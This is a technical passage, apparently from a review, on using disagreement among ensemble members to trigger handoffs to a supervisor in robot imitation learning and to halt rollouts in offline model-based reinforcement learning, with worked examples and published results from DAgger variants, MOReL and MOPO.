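A remedy has to turn shared error into individual error, because adding individual error alone raises disagreement but makes the ensemble less accurate. Suppose a change to the earlier ensemble moves 0.4 of the variance from the shared part to the individual part, leaving 0.5 in each. Disagreement rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the squared error of the five-member mean falls from 0.92 to 0.6. If the change instead leaves the shared variance at 0.9 and adds 0.4 to the individual variance, the squared error rises to 1.0. Disagreement is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether a change helped.

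Bootstrapped samples all come from the same recordings, so none contains a situation that the recordings lack. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give an extreme example in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If an agent has never received a reward, every bootstrap sample consists of zeros, and all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) divides the uncertainty measured by bootstrapping into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to randomness in training, and finds that the second appears to be larger. An ordinary ensemble already captures that part, which is another reason to expect little from resampling. This result supports using ordinary ensembles to measure how much the answer would change on retraining, but not to measure how wrong it is.

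Osband and colleagues' own remedy is to give each member a randomised prior function, a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the fixed network and a trainable one:

1. Draw a random prior function pₖ for member k and freeze it.
2. Perturb the training data, by adding noise or by bootstrapping.
3. Train the other network, fₖ, so that fₖ + pₖ fits the perturbed data.
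4. Use fₖ + pₖ as the member's prediction.

Where there are data, the trainable part learns to compensate for the prior, and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces it to compensate, so the differences between the priors remain. In the earlier two-weight example, the members disagreed at (1, 2) only because w₂ kept its random starting value. Many engineers add a penalty on large weights, which would shrink w₂ to zero in every member and leave them all predicting 3. With a prior function p₁x₁ + p₂x₂, the penalty applies only to the trainable part. The prediction at (1, 2) is then about 3 + 2p₂, and the members still disagree because p₂ differs between them.

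For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that each member trained in this way is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data and the prior. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the size of the disagreement still depends on how large the engineer makes the priors. Osband and colleagues designed the method for exploration, where it clearly beat ensembles without priors. It should make members disagree more reliably far from the data, but it doesn't help with errors from a miscalibrated sensor, because each member still learns to fit the wrong angles.

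Repulsion is a more direct approach, in which training rewards the members for disagreeing:

loss = average loss of the members − λ × disagreement

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested four versions of this idea in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers and also allowed λ to be negative, which discourages disagreement. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no clear effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the strongest setting reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

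They attribute this to large classifiers being mostly correct and confident. When every member correctly gives a cat a probability near 1, members can disagree only if some of them give it a lower probability. In their tests, a standard ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which repulsion raised disagreement. Using repulsion in a handoff trigger would therefore cause more false alarms.

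Steering angles have no such ceiling, and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues therefore predicted that repulsion would do less harm when the outputs are numbers, and they confirmed that large ensembles with such outputs can benefit from it. Repulsion is thus more promising for control than one would expect from the headline figures. But they judged success by prediction quality, and a more accurate average does not by itself make disagreement a better warning of failure.

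Varying the architecture seems closer to what Knight and Leveson's students did. Abe and colleagues built 1,477 mixed ensembles, each combining four networks of similar accuracy but usually different architectures. These did slightly better than ensembles of four equally good networks with the same architecture. Using stronger networks helped far more, even though strong networks with different architectures made very similar predictions. In their 2022 experiments, Abe and colleagues had likewise found that mixed ensembles lost as much accuracy on unfamiliar images as single networks of the same quality did.

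Networks with different designs still share any flaws in the pictures they were all trained on. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to increase diversity and found significant gains only for small networks or where the members had access to other training data. For a robot, that data would be demonstrations from other drivers, places or sensors. If one of the five steering networks had trained on roads with fallen branches, it could have output −15 degrees while the others output 2 or 3. The variance would have jumped from 0.24 to about 49, triggering a request for help.

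## Simulated training with policy ensembles that call a supervisor

In interactive imitation learning, a robot can collect demonstrations it lacks, such as how to steer around a fallen branch, by handing control to a supervisor when it gets into trouble and learning from what the supervisor does next. During training, the trigger should hand over control both to keep the robot out of danger and to collect actions the robot can learn from. Researchers can use simulations to measure how well ensemble disagreement serves each purpose.

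### DAgger and SafeDAgger

Most methods of this kind build on DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
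4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can also take over at random steps, with a probability that shrinks from round to round.

The gain comes from training on states that the policy itself reaches. Suppose each step of a run carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy makes a mistake in a share ε of the states the expert visits. Over T steps, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because a single mistake may lead to states in which every later action is wrong too. If T is 100 and ε is 1%, T²ε is 100, the highest total penalty a run can have.

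Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states that DAgger's own policies visit and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 5, the bound for the same T and ε is only about 5.

DAgger does nothing to prevent a crash during training, since the robot carries out the half-trained policy's actions. It also needs the expert's answer for every state. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that this exhausts a human driver, who also gives worse answers when the car does not respond to them. Their method, SafeDAgger, hands control to the expert when the gap between the two steering angles is too large:

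‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² > τ

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s, π*(s) is the expert's, and τ is the threshold. Checking this directly would take the expert's answer at every step, so a second network learns to predict from the camera image whether the gap exceeds τ. The expert drives in the states that this network flags, and only those states join the training data.

In a car-racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer answers from the expert than DAgger did and produced a policy that drove more laps without crashing. But the second network is trained on past gaps between the policy's actions and the expert's, so its predictions may fail in unfamiliar states, where the policy is also least reliable.

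### The doubt rule and the discrepancy rule

Menda and colleagues objected that no single value of τ suits every state. A steering error of 5 degrees may be harmless on an open road but not beside a wall, so the permitted gap should shrink as danger gets closer. A robot trained only on demonstrations has no information about where the danger is, so they assume that unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. Their method, EnsembleDAgger, detects these states using the variance across an ensemble of policies.

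Written out, the two conditions for letting the policy act during training are:

doubt rule: σ² ≤ χ

discrepancy rule: ‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ

where σ² is the variance of the members' actions, ā is their average, a* is the expert's action, and χ and τ are thresholds. Otherwise the expert acts. If χ is very large, only the discrepancy rule matters, and the method becomes SafeDAgger with a perfect second network. If τ is very large, only the doubt rule matters.

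Menda and colleagues compared the two rules on the ten-network pendulum task mentioned earlier, in which a weak motor has to balance the pendulum. Even the expert, a hand-designed controller, cannot recover from some positions, and they counted a run as a failure if it reached one of them.

They first set the thresholds so that both rules let the policy act in the same number of states. The doubt rule allowed it to act in the low-variance states near the expert's data. The states allowed by the discrepancy rule were scattered and often dangerous, because a barely trained policy sometimes matches the expert by luck, and a match in one state doesn't indicate that the policy will act correctly in the next.

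They then fixed the thresholds in advance and ran six rounds of training 30 times. The doubt rule had no failures. The discrepancy rule had failures at both thresholds they tried, and the stricter threshold led to fewer failures but slowed learning. Even if the 180 runs under the doubt rule had been independent, which they were not, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7% (at 95% confidence).

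The doubt rule also let the policy act in far fewer states, which makes failures easier to avoid. But this caution can't fully explain the results, because policies trained under the rule also learned faster. The policy would move the pendulum to the edge of the states it knew, where the expert took over and showed it what to do next.

The other test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six controlled joints. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the learner was an ensemble of five small networks. Nothing in this task counts as a crash, so Menda and colleagues used the combined score of learner and expert during training as a stand-in for safety. They ran the training 100 times at each of five thresholds per rule. For the same loss of combined score, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule. Applying both rules together always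 raised the combined score, but it improved the learner's policy at only one of five settings, and only slightly.

In these tests, disagreement beat a rule that knew the expert's action at every step. This is a strong result because the robot can compute disagreement without the expert. However, Menda and colleagues chose tasks in which unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones. Familiarity can also be measured without an ensemble. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses the distance from the current state to the K-th nearest state that the expert has labelled. On simulated robots, its learner matched or exceeded the expert's reward. The learner finishes each run alone and queries the expert afterwards, so the expert doesn't have to take over, but nothing protects the robot during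 the run.

### Familiar but dangerous states

The mountain road described earlier is what roboticists call a bottleneck, a part of the task that leaves little room for error, however familiar it is. Other bottlenecks include bringing a spoon close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a crowded shelf. Ensemble members tend to agree in a bottleneck because every demonstration passes through it.

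Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added a second test for this case. Their trigger uses two scores:

Novelty(s) = the variance across members, averaged over the components of the action

Risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s))

and hands off if either one exceeds its threshold. Q is a learned estimate of the probability that the policy will reach the goal from state s. In training, its target is 1 at the goal and, everywhere else, 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next state. A state 100 steps before certain success therefore has a risk of about 0.01, and one from which half the runs fail has a risk of about 0.5. The risk estimate is reliable only near states it was trained on, so the novelty test has to cover the rest.

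Control returns to the policy when its action is close to the supervisor's and the risk is below a second, stricter threshold. Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds from an intervention budget, here a target of 1% of time steps.

Hoque and colleagues tested the trigger on a simulated arm that has to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Both the grasp and the threading are bottlenecks. They trained an ensemble of five policies on 30 demonstrations, then for 10,000 steps during which a person at a keyboard took over when asked. They also trained versions with one of the two tests removed, and one in which the person watched throughout and decided when to step in.

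| Trigger | Supervisor's actions during training | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and risk | 4,153 | 73 | 20 |
| Novelty only | 936 | 49 | 18 |
| Risk only | 2,555 | 49 | 12 |
| Person decides | 1,705 | 57 | 20 |
| SafeDAgger | 1,540 | 24 | 17 |

The policy trained with both tests performed best when acting alone, but some of its lead may come from more data, since it learned from more than four times as many corrections as the novelty-only policy. The amount of data cannot explain all the differences, because the risk-only policy had nearly three times as many corrections as the novelty-only policy and did no better. Each row comes from a single round of training, so the figures do not show how much the results depend on chance.

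The runs in which the robot could ask for help test more directly whether disagreement makes a good trigger. Without the disagreement test, the robot asked for help only 0.33 times per successful run, compared with 1.35 times for the full version, and failed in eight of 20 runs. The full version succeeded in all 20, a difference too large to put down to chance. The version without the risk test succeeded in 18, which could differ from 20 by chance, so this experiment gives little evidence that adding a risk test to a novelty test makes rescues more reliable. The supervisor was also rescuing a different policy in each version, which makes the versions harder to compare.

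### A sudden turn and a safe curve

ThriftyDAgger became a standard baseline for newer triggers. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) plotted an ensemble's variance during runs in a driving simulator and found both missed and unnecessary requests for help. When the car in front turned sharply right, the variance stayed below the threshold, although the expert would have taken over. On a curve that the policy could already round safely, the variance was high enough to trigger a request.

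Cai and colleagues say the event was missed because variance stays low in states the policy has met often, even if the policy still acts differently from the expert there. This is again the problem of shared error, since all the members may have learned the same poor response. The unnecessary request is the opposite case, because members can choose different steering angles when any of their choices would be acceptable.

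Their own method, AIM, replaces the ensemble with a learned score that predicts whether the expert would take over. Training pushes the score towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for policy actions that differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. Another training term carries high scores back to earlier steps, so that the score can trigger a request for help before the policy makes the mistake.

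In the main test, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of an expert's attention, and the trained policies then drove without help on new road maps. Policies trained with AIM reached their destination in 82% of runs, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the term that carries scores backwards, the rate for AIM fell to 57%. In a maze of four rooms, AIM succeeded in 63% of runs after about 400 expert steps, while EnsembleDAgger reached 38% and ThriftyDAgger 42% after 2,000.

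The expert was in control for 24% of steps under AIM and 21% under ThriftyDAgger, so AIM's advantage on the driving task came from the timing of its requests rather than from less use of the expert. The figure for EnsembleDAgger was 55%, which suggests that its fixed threshold was too low and that a higher one might have narrowed the gap. The success rates measure how well the finished policies performed, not how many accidents each trigger prevented during training.

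The experts were neural networks. In the first two runs, the expert decided when to step in, and it did so whenever its action differed enough from the policy's. AIM learns to predict this same rule, but a person may take over for less consistent reasons. AIM also learns its score from the states in its data, and nothing in the method makes the score rise in states unlike them, which disagreement was meant to detect.

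### Several valid actions

Menda and colleagues assumed that the expert mostly has one way of acting in each state. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, examined what happens when that is false. In their simplest example, a robot has to get past a circle, and the demonstrators go around it on either side. Where the paths divide, ensemble members choose different sides, so the variance is high even though the state is familiar and every plan is sound.

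Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road, and the five members of its ensemble output steering angles of −10, −10, 10, 10 and 10 degrees. The variance is 96, far above the earlier threshold of 4. This is a false alarm if the car would follow any one member, since each would steer it past the obstacle, but not if the car would steer at the average, 2 degrees, and hit it.

Lee and colleagues used diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a sequence of actions. When demonstrations take two different routes, such a policy can learn both and pick one each time. Their method, Diff-DAgger, needs only one policy rather than an ensemble. It adds noise to the planned actions and measures how badly the network predicts that noise. The error is usually small for plans that resemble the training data, so Diff-DAgger calls the supervisor when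 the error stays above nearly all the errors on that data for a set number of steps.

To test the triggers, Lee and colleagues let partly trained policies attempt four simulated tasks 100 times each without help, and recorded when each trigger would have fired. In one version of the pushing task, the demonstrations came from two experts, one trained to turn the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The table shows the percentage of failed runs in which each trigger fired, followed by the percentage of successful runs in which it fired needlessly.

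| Task | Ensemble variance | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 81 / 69 | 95 / 79 | 88 / 23 |
| Pushing, one expert | 100 / 89 | 100 / 98 | 83 / 8 |
| Pushing, two experts | 29 / 10 | 58 / 34 | 100 / 48 |
| Plugging in a charger | 22 / 73 | 26 / 69 | 68 / 18 |

With a second expert, the ensemble missed 71% of the failures and raised fewer false alarms, although the circle example suggests it should raise more. Lee and colleagues think this is because the two experts' diverging plans already produce high variance on the training data. The threshold is set from that data, so it rises too, and unfamiliar states no longer stand out. When several actions are valid, a fixed threshold therefore causes false alarms, while one fitted to the training data causes missed failures.

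The two pushing tests differed in their trigger settings as well as in the number of experts. The figures for plugging in a charger deserve less weight, because the overall accuracies published for the two ensemble methods are impossible given these rates.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies with each trigger, using either exact object positions or camera images as input, which gave eight simulated comparisons. With the same number of demonstrations, EnsembleDAgger did worse than plain behaviour cloning in seven of them and ThriftyDAgger in six. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but not all of them are. In stacking from exact positions, EnsembleDAgger succeeded in 72% of runs, compared with 89% for cloning. Demonstrations that begin with a handoff are shorter than complete ones, which puts any trigger at a disadvantage here. Diff-DAgger still beat cloning in all eight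 comparisons, so a trigger that fires at the wrong times can evidently be worse for learning than no trigger.

### The best moment to take over

A robot may learn less from requesting help early than from requesting it late, though an early request seems safer. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only when the expert took over in a simulated task where a robot opens a drawer and has to grasp an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. They tested six fixed takeover steps and retrained the policy on the same number of expert actions each time. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80.

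An immediate takeover uses many of the expert's actions to open the drawer, which the robot can already do. If the takeover comes too late, the demonstration may leave out part of the grasp the robot needs to learn. A trigger with a low threshold could therefore keep a robot safe but produce demonstrations that teach it poorly. Waiting carried little risk in this experiment because Zhao and colleagues assumed that the expert, a program written for the task, could finish from any state in which it took over.

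Some recent triggers are based only on visible signs of trouble, not on the policy. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) use a pretrained model to estimate from camera images how much of the task is complete, and they call the supervisor when progress drops or stalls. They tested how well several triggers told failing runs from successful ones on four simulated tasks, scoring each trigger by the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. At its best setting, their trigger scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than ThriftyDAgger or Diff-DAgger.

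This kind of trigger still works when several actions are valid, since going either way around an obstacle counts as progress. But it reacts only after something has started to go wrong, and a robot may miss the same grasp for several seconds before the stall is clear. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that this limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. Disagreement can in principle give a warning before anything goes wrong, so it may still be useful in those settings even if it is less accurate overall.

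### Supervisors who never hesitate

Nearly all the supervisors in these simulations were programs, which don't hesitate or tire as people do. The peg task had a human supervisor, but the simulator paused until they pressed a key. Cai and colleagues say they used networks because trials with people take a long time and vary widely, and they list the assumption of a faultless expert as a limitation.

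These experiments therefore cannot show whether a warning comes early enough for a person. Lee and colleagues' simulated robots act 20 times a second, so if a supervisor needed two seconds to notice a request and understand the scene, the policy would take another 40 actions before the supervisor could respond. In the same two seconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres. A trigger that fires one step before failure becomes unavoidable can look perfect with a simulated supervisor, even though a human could not respond in time.

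Simulation also understates the harm of false alarms. In the pushing task with one expert, the ensemble variance trigger fired in 89% of successful runs. That doesn't matter to a simulated supervisor, but a person would probably start to ignore the alarms. Comparisons between triggers are more trustworthy than the absolute success rates, since every trigger had the same ideal supervisor. Even the ranking could change with human supervisors, because delay hurts a late trigger most and fatigue hurts one that fires too often.

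### Abrupt changes of control

The switch itself can do harm. If the members steer at 2.4 degrees and the supervisor at −15, a handoff turns the wheel by more than 17 degrees in a single control step. An arm moving slowly over a table can absorb such a jump, but a running robot may fall over. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, replaces the switch with a blend of the expert's action and those of the members. The robot carries out the action c that minimises

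Σₖ wₖ |aₖ − c|ᵖ

where the aₖ are the proposed actions and the wₖ are their weights. If p is 1, the result is the weighted median, which ignores a stray proposal, and if p is 2 it is the weighted mean. The method picks p at each step from the way the proposals are spread out. A member's weight depends on how confident it is, and the expert's weight grows when its action lies outside the range of the members' proposals. The robot's action therefore shifts gradually towards the expert's as the members become less reliable.

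CubeDAgger makes two further changes to EnsembleDAgger. During training, it keeps the members' outputs within a set distance of the expert's action, so that a threshold chosen in advance has a known meaning. It also adds slowly varying noise to the members' actions, so that the robot visits a wider range of states without shaking.

Kobayashi compared the methods on three simulated robots: an arm that pushes an object, a HalfCheetah that runs on its head, and a six-legged walker. Each experiment used ten ensemble members that shared most of one network, and 21 random seeds. EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy threshold caused large drops in performance during data collection. A strict threshold avoided the drops, but the trained policies were less robust to random disturbances. Blending produced policies as robust as those from the loose threshold, with less loss of performance during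 collection, and the added noise made them even more robust.

A short trial with a physical four-legged robot revealed a problem with EnsembleDAgger that had not appeared in the simulations. The robot had to scoop up three balls in a net while a person steered it with a hand controller. The policy kept control while making mistakes, and the person had to give exaggerated commands to regain control. When control switched, those commands took effect all at once, and the robot hit the walls. Kobayashi stopped after one attempt because of the strain on the operator.

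With CubeDAgger, the person completed three 30-minute sessions, and the resulting policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. But the blend needs an action from the supervisor at every step, so it loses the main attraction of a trigger, which is freeing the person to do something else until the robot signals for help.

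## Benchmark tests of dynamics models that stop when they disagree

The imitation methods above need a supervisor on call while the robot learns. Offline reinforcement learning needs neither a supervisor nor a robot during training. The learner produces a policy from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, without trying any actions itself. This suits fields such as healthcare and industrial automation, where records are plentiful and experiments can be dangerous.

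One approach is to fit a dynamics model to the recordings and train the policy on rollouts inside that model. Researchers can also fit several models and use the disagreement among them to decide where to stop each rollout. They test such methods mainly on benchmarks that combine simulated robots with standard sets of recordings.

### How a policy exploits a learned model

A dynamics model is usually accurate near its training data. Elsewhere, the reward it predicts may be too high or too low. These errors would partly cancel out if the policy chose unfamiliar actions at random, but training favours the actions with the highest predicted reward, and so favours overestimates.

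Suppose a hundred unfamiliar actions all really earn 0, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions average about 0, but the highest is typically around 2.5. In this example of model exploitation, a policy trained inside the model learns to take the action with the highest prediction, which earns 0 in the real world. A robot that could practise would try the action, earn nothing and correct its model, but an offline learner can't try it.

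### How MOReL halts a rollout

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed ending each rollout at the point where the models stop agreeing. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of four dynamics models on the recordings.
2. For a state s and an action a, compute D(s, a), the largest pairwise distance between the members' predictions of the next state.
3. Label the pair (s, a) "known" if D is no higher than a threshold, and "unknown" otherwise.
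4. Run the policy inside the learned model. At the first unknown pair, send the rollout to an extra state called HALT, which has a low reward and which no action can leave.
5. Adjust the policy to earn more reward in these rollouts, and go back to step 4.

In the theoretical version, the low reward repeats forever, but in practice the program ends the rollout and applies a single penalty equal to the lowest reward in the recordings minus a fixed amount.

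The threshold comes from the recordings too. Kidambi and colleagues compute D for every recorded pair, take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and set

threshold = μ + βσ

Kidambi and colleagues try values of β in steps of 5, from 0 up to the point where the threshold equals the largest D in the recordings. Raw disagreement has no absolute meaning, as Young's formula showed, so this rule measures it against the same ensemble's disagreement on familiar data. But β still has to be chosen. They chose their settings by running policies in the real simulator, which someone with only recordings could not do.

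Suppose four models predict how many metres a car will advance along a winding road in the next step, and the reward is that distance. On the recordings, their disagreement, D, has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With β at 5, the threshold is 0.15 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.4. Halting carries a penalty of 50, and the rollout follows the first model's predictions.

| Step | Action | Four predictions (m) | D (m) | Result |
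|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow the road | 3.0, 3.1, 3.0, 3.1 | 0.1 | Known, reward 3.0 |
| 2 | Follow the road | 3.2, 3.3, 3.1, 3.2 | 0.2 | Known, reward 3.2 |
| 3 | Cut across the grass | 9.0, 2.5, 4.0, 0.5 | 8.5 | Unknown, HALT, reward −50 |

No recording shows a car on grass, so the models are extrapolating at step 3. Without the halt, the three steps would earn 15.2, more than the roughly 9.3 for following the road throughout, so training would teach the car to cut corners. The halt lowers their total to −43.8, and training teaches the car to stay on the road. The rule would penalize the shortcut even if the first model were right about the grass.

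### What the guarantee covers

Let J be a policy's true expected total reward and Ĵ its expected total in the model with halts. Rewards lie between −R and R, HALT gives −R at every step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one. If the model has the right starting states, Kidambi and colleagues' theorem becomes

Ĵ ≤ J + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

Ĵ ≥ J − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − 2R·E[γᵀ]/(1 − γ)

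Here α is the largest error the model can make on any known pair. The error is the total variation distance, which is the largest possible difference between the model's probability for an event and its true probability. T is the step at which the policy would first reach an unknown pair in the real world.

The upper limit on Ĵ prevents policies from seriously exploiting the model's errors, because no policy's predicted total reward can exceed its true total by more than the error term. The lower limit shows how much halting can reduce the prediction. If R is 1 and γ is 0.99, total reward lies between −100 and 100. Halting could lower a good policy's predicted total by up to 73 if the policy would reach an unknown pair at step 100, but by only 1.3 if it would do so at step 500. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues construct a task in which any method restricted to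 the recordings does almost as badly.

The error term is much harder to keep small. With the same R and γ, an α of 0.01 makes it 198, nearly the whole range of possible totals. Reducing it to 10 would take an α of about 0.0005. On a deterministic simulator, the theorem gives no useful information about models like MOReL's, which predict a bell curve around the next state. The distance between a bell curve and a single outcome is always 1, however narrow and well placed the curve is.

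The theorem also assumes a detector that labels a state-action pair "known" only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. MOReL instead uses a threshold on ensemble disagreement, which misses errors that all the models share, so only experiments can show whether it stops rollouts in the right places.

### Scores on simulated robots

Kidambi and colleagues first tested MOReL on four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah. Each robot had five data sets of a million recorded steps each. MOReL had the best average result on 12 of the 20 data sets, and the next best method led on five.

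They also used D4RL, a public benchmark on which random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. Over 12 data sets, MOReL averaged 64.4. CQL, which has no dynamics model and instead trains its Q-function to give low values to unfamiliar actions, averaged 54.9. But *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) points out that MOReL's scores come from a later version of D4RL with better recordings, so some of the lead may be due to the data.

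MOReL also does very badly on some datasets, which the average doesn't show. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MOReL scored 8.4 on recordings of an expert HalfCheetah, while CQL scored 97.3. An expert's recordings cover few states, so a policy may quickly reach states where the models disagree and trigger a halt.

The most informative experiment for designing a trigger varied the threshold on Hopper. The table gives each threshold as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the recordings.

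| Threshold | Reward predicted in the model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No halting | 3,656 | 2,810 |

Without halts, the model overestimated the policy's performance by 30%. Strict thresholds made the model underestimate performance and also produced worse policies, because rollouts kept ending before the robot had learned to run. The best policy came from halting only when disagreement exceeded its highest level in the recordings. The policy trained without halts scored 78% as high. Kidambi and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this test, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

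Halting carried no penalty in this experiment. This worked because the robot receives reward for moving forward, and a halted rollout receives no further reward. In a task that penalizes every step, for example for fuel use, halting would avoid further penalties, so training would push the policy towards states where the models disagree.

Halting also cannot make up for poor training data. When MOReL learned from recordings of random actions instead of a half-trained policy, its reward fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant.

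### A graded penalty instead of a halt

MOPO, another offline method from 2020, lets the rollout continue but reduces the reward where the models are uncertain. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives its uncertainty score, which leads to the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

where Σᵢ is the variance that model i predicts for the next state and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the largest predicted variance on the grass is 4. If λ is 1, the shortcut earns 9 − 4 = 5, which is still better than the road. If λ is 5, it earns −11. The weight therefore does the job of MOReL's threshold, but a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

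MOPO's score is the largest amount of noise that any single model predicts, not how much the models disagree. Models that confidently predicted 9.0 and 0.5 metres would therefore incur almost no penalty. The score measures aleatoric uncertainty, although it is meant to detect a lack of knowledge.

A graded penalty can make training easier. Kidambi and colleagues found that strict halting could make training slow or erratic because rollouts end abruptly. In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) instead train the Q-function to give lower values to states where dynamics models disagree, which draws the policy back towards familiar states. Handing off control is still a yes-or-no decision, however, so a robot that uses a graded score must compare it with a threshold at some point.

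### How well disagreement tracks the model's error

Benchmark scores reflect a whole method, including its policy training and settings. Lu and colleagues tested the uncertainty scores separately by comparing them with the model's true prediction error. They first trained models on one set of recordings and tested them on recordings of the same robot running other policies.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues reproduced model exploitation by training policies inside the model with no penalty and picking the five whose reward the model overestimated most. They then loaded the imagined states and actions into the real simulator, one step at a time, to find the true outcomes. The table shows rank correlations between each score and the true error, where 1 means both rank the steps in the same order.

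| Score | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the combined prediction | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest pairwise distance (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

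The standard deviation in the top row is the square root of the total variance given earlier, so it combines disagreement with predicted noise. The largest pairwise distance did slightly worse, and its threshold has to change with the size of the ensemble because the distance tends to grow as members are added. The divergence was nearly useless here. Lu and colleagues think such scores depend too heavily on how well each member estimates its own noise.

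On HalfCheetah, every useful score was less accurate when a policy was exploiting the model, which is when a trigger matters most. A policy that favors overrated actions will tend to exploit the errors that a trigger misses.

Lu and colleagues also treated the scores as alarms for the largest errors. When they counted the worst 10% of steps as errors, a step with an error had a higher standard deviation than a step without one about 90% of the time. For the worst 1%, that figure rose to 93%, but the average precision was only 0.25, so roughly three in four alarms would be false. If alarms were raised at random, 99 in 100 would be false.

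The scores were worse at finding the states farthest from the recordings, at 79% instead of 90% for the top 10%. This helps a planner, since a model can be right about a state it has never seen, but it also means low disagreement doesn't prove that a state is familiar. The errors came in spikes, and some rollouts returned to realistic states afterwards, so a hard halt can discard useful experience.

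Halting itself may not explain MOReL's lead over MOPO. With Lu and colleagues' code, MOPO averaged 34.2 on D4RL. Its average rose to 65.2, about the same as MOReL's 64.4, when an automatic search chose the score, penalty weight, rollout length and number of models for each data set. The search chose the standard deviation or variance for nine of the 12 data sets and never chose the largest pairwise distance. With a single setting for all the data sets, MOPO still averaged 49.0.

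Even a perfect estimate of model error would not be a perfect guide to decisions. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with two models of a diabetic patient. The model with the lower prediction error ranks the best insulin plan last. The less accurate model ranks it first because its errors do not move predicted glucose out of the correct range. Similarly, a robot's models might disagree about how a loose cable will swing even though the swing does not affect the task.

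### Sampling from several models

Some recent methods drop the penalty altogether. Lin and colleagues' method, PSPO, maintains a belief over ten dynamics models, which is a set of weights that sum to 1. It draws models according to these weights to generate the rollouts. The weight of model T is

P(T) ∝ exp(−βF(T))

where F(T) measures how badly the model's predictions fit the current Q-function, and β here controls how strongly the fit matters. If β is 1 and two models have scores of 0.5 and 2.5, the better-fitting one gets about 7.4 times the weight. Instead of treating the grass as forbidden, training would sometimes simulate a fast crossing and sometimes a slow one, and the policy would learn from the mixture.

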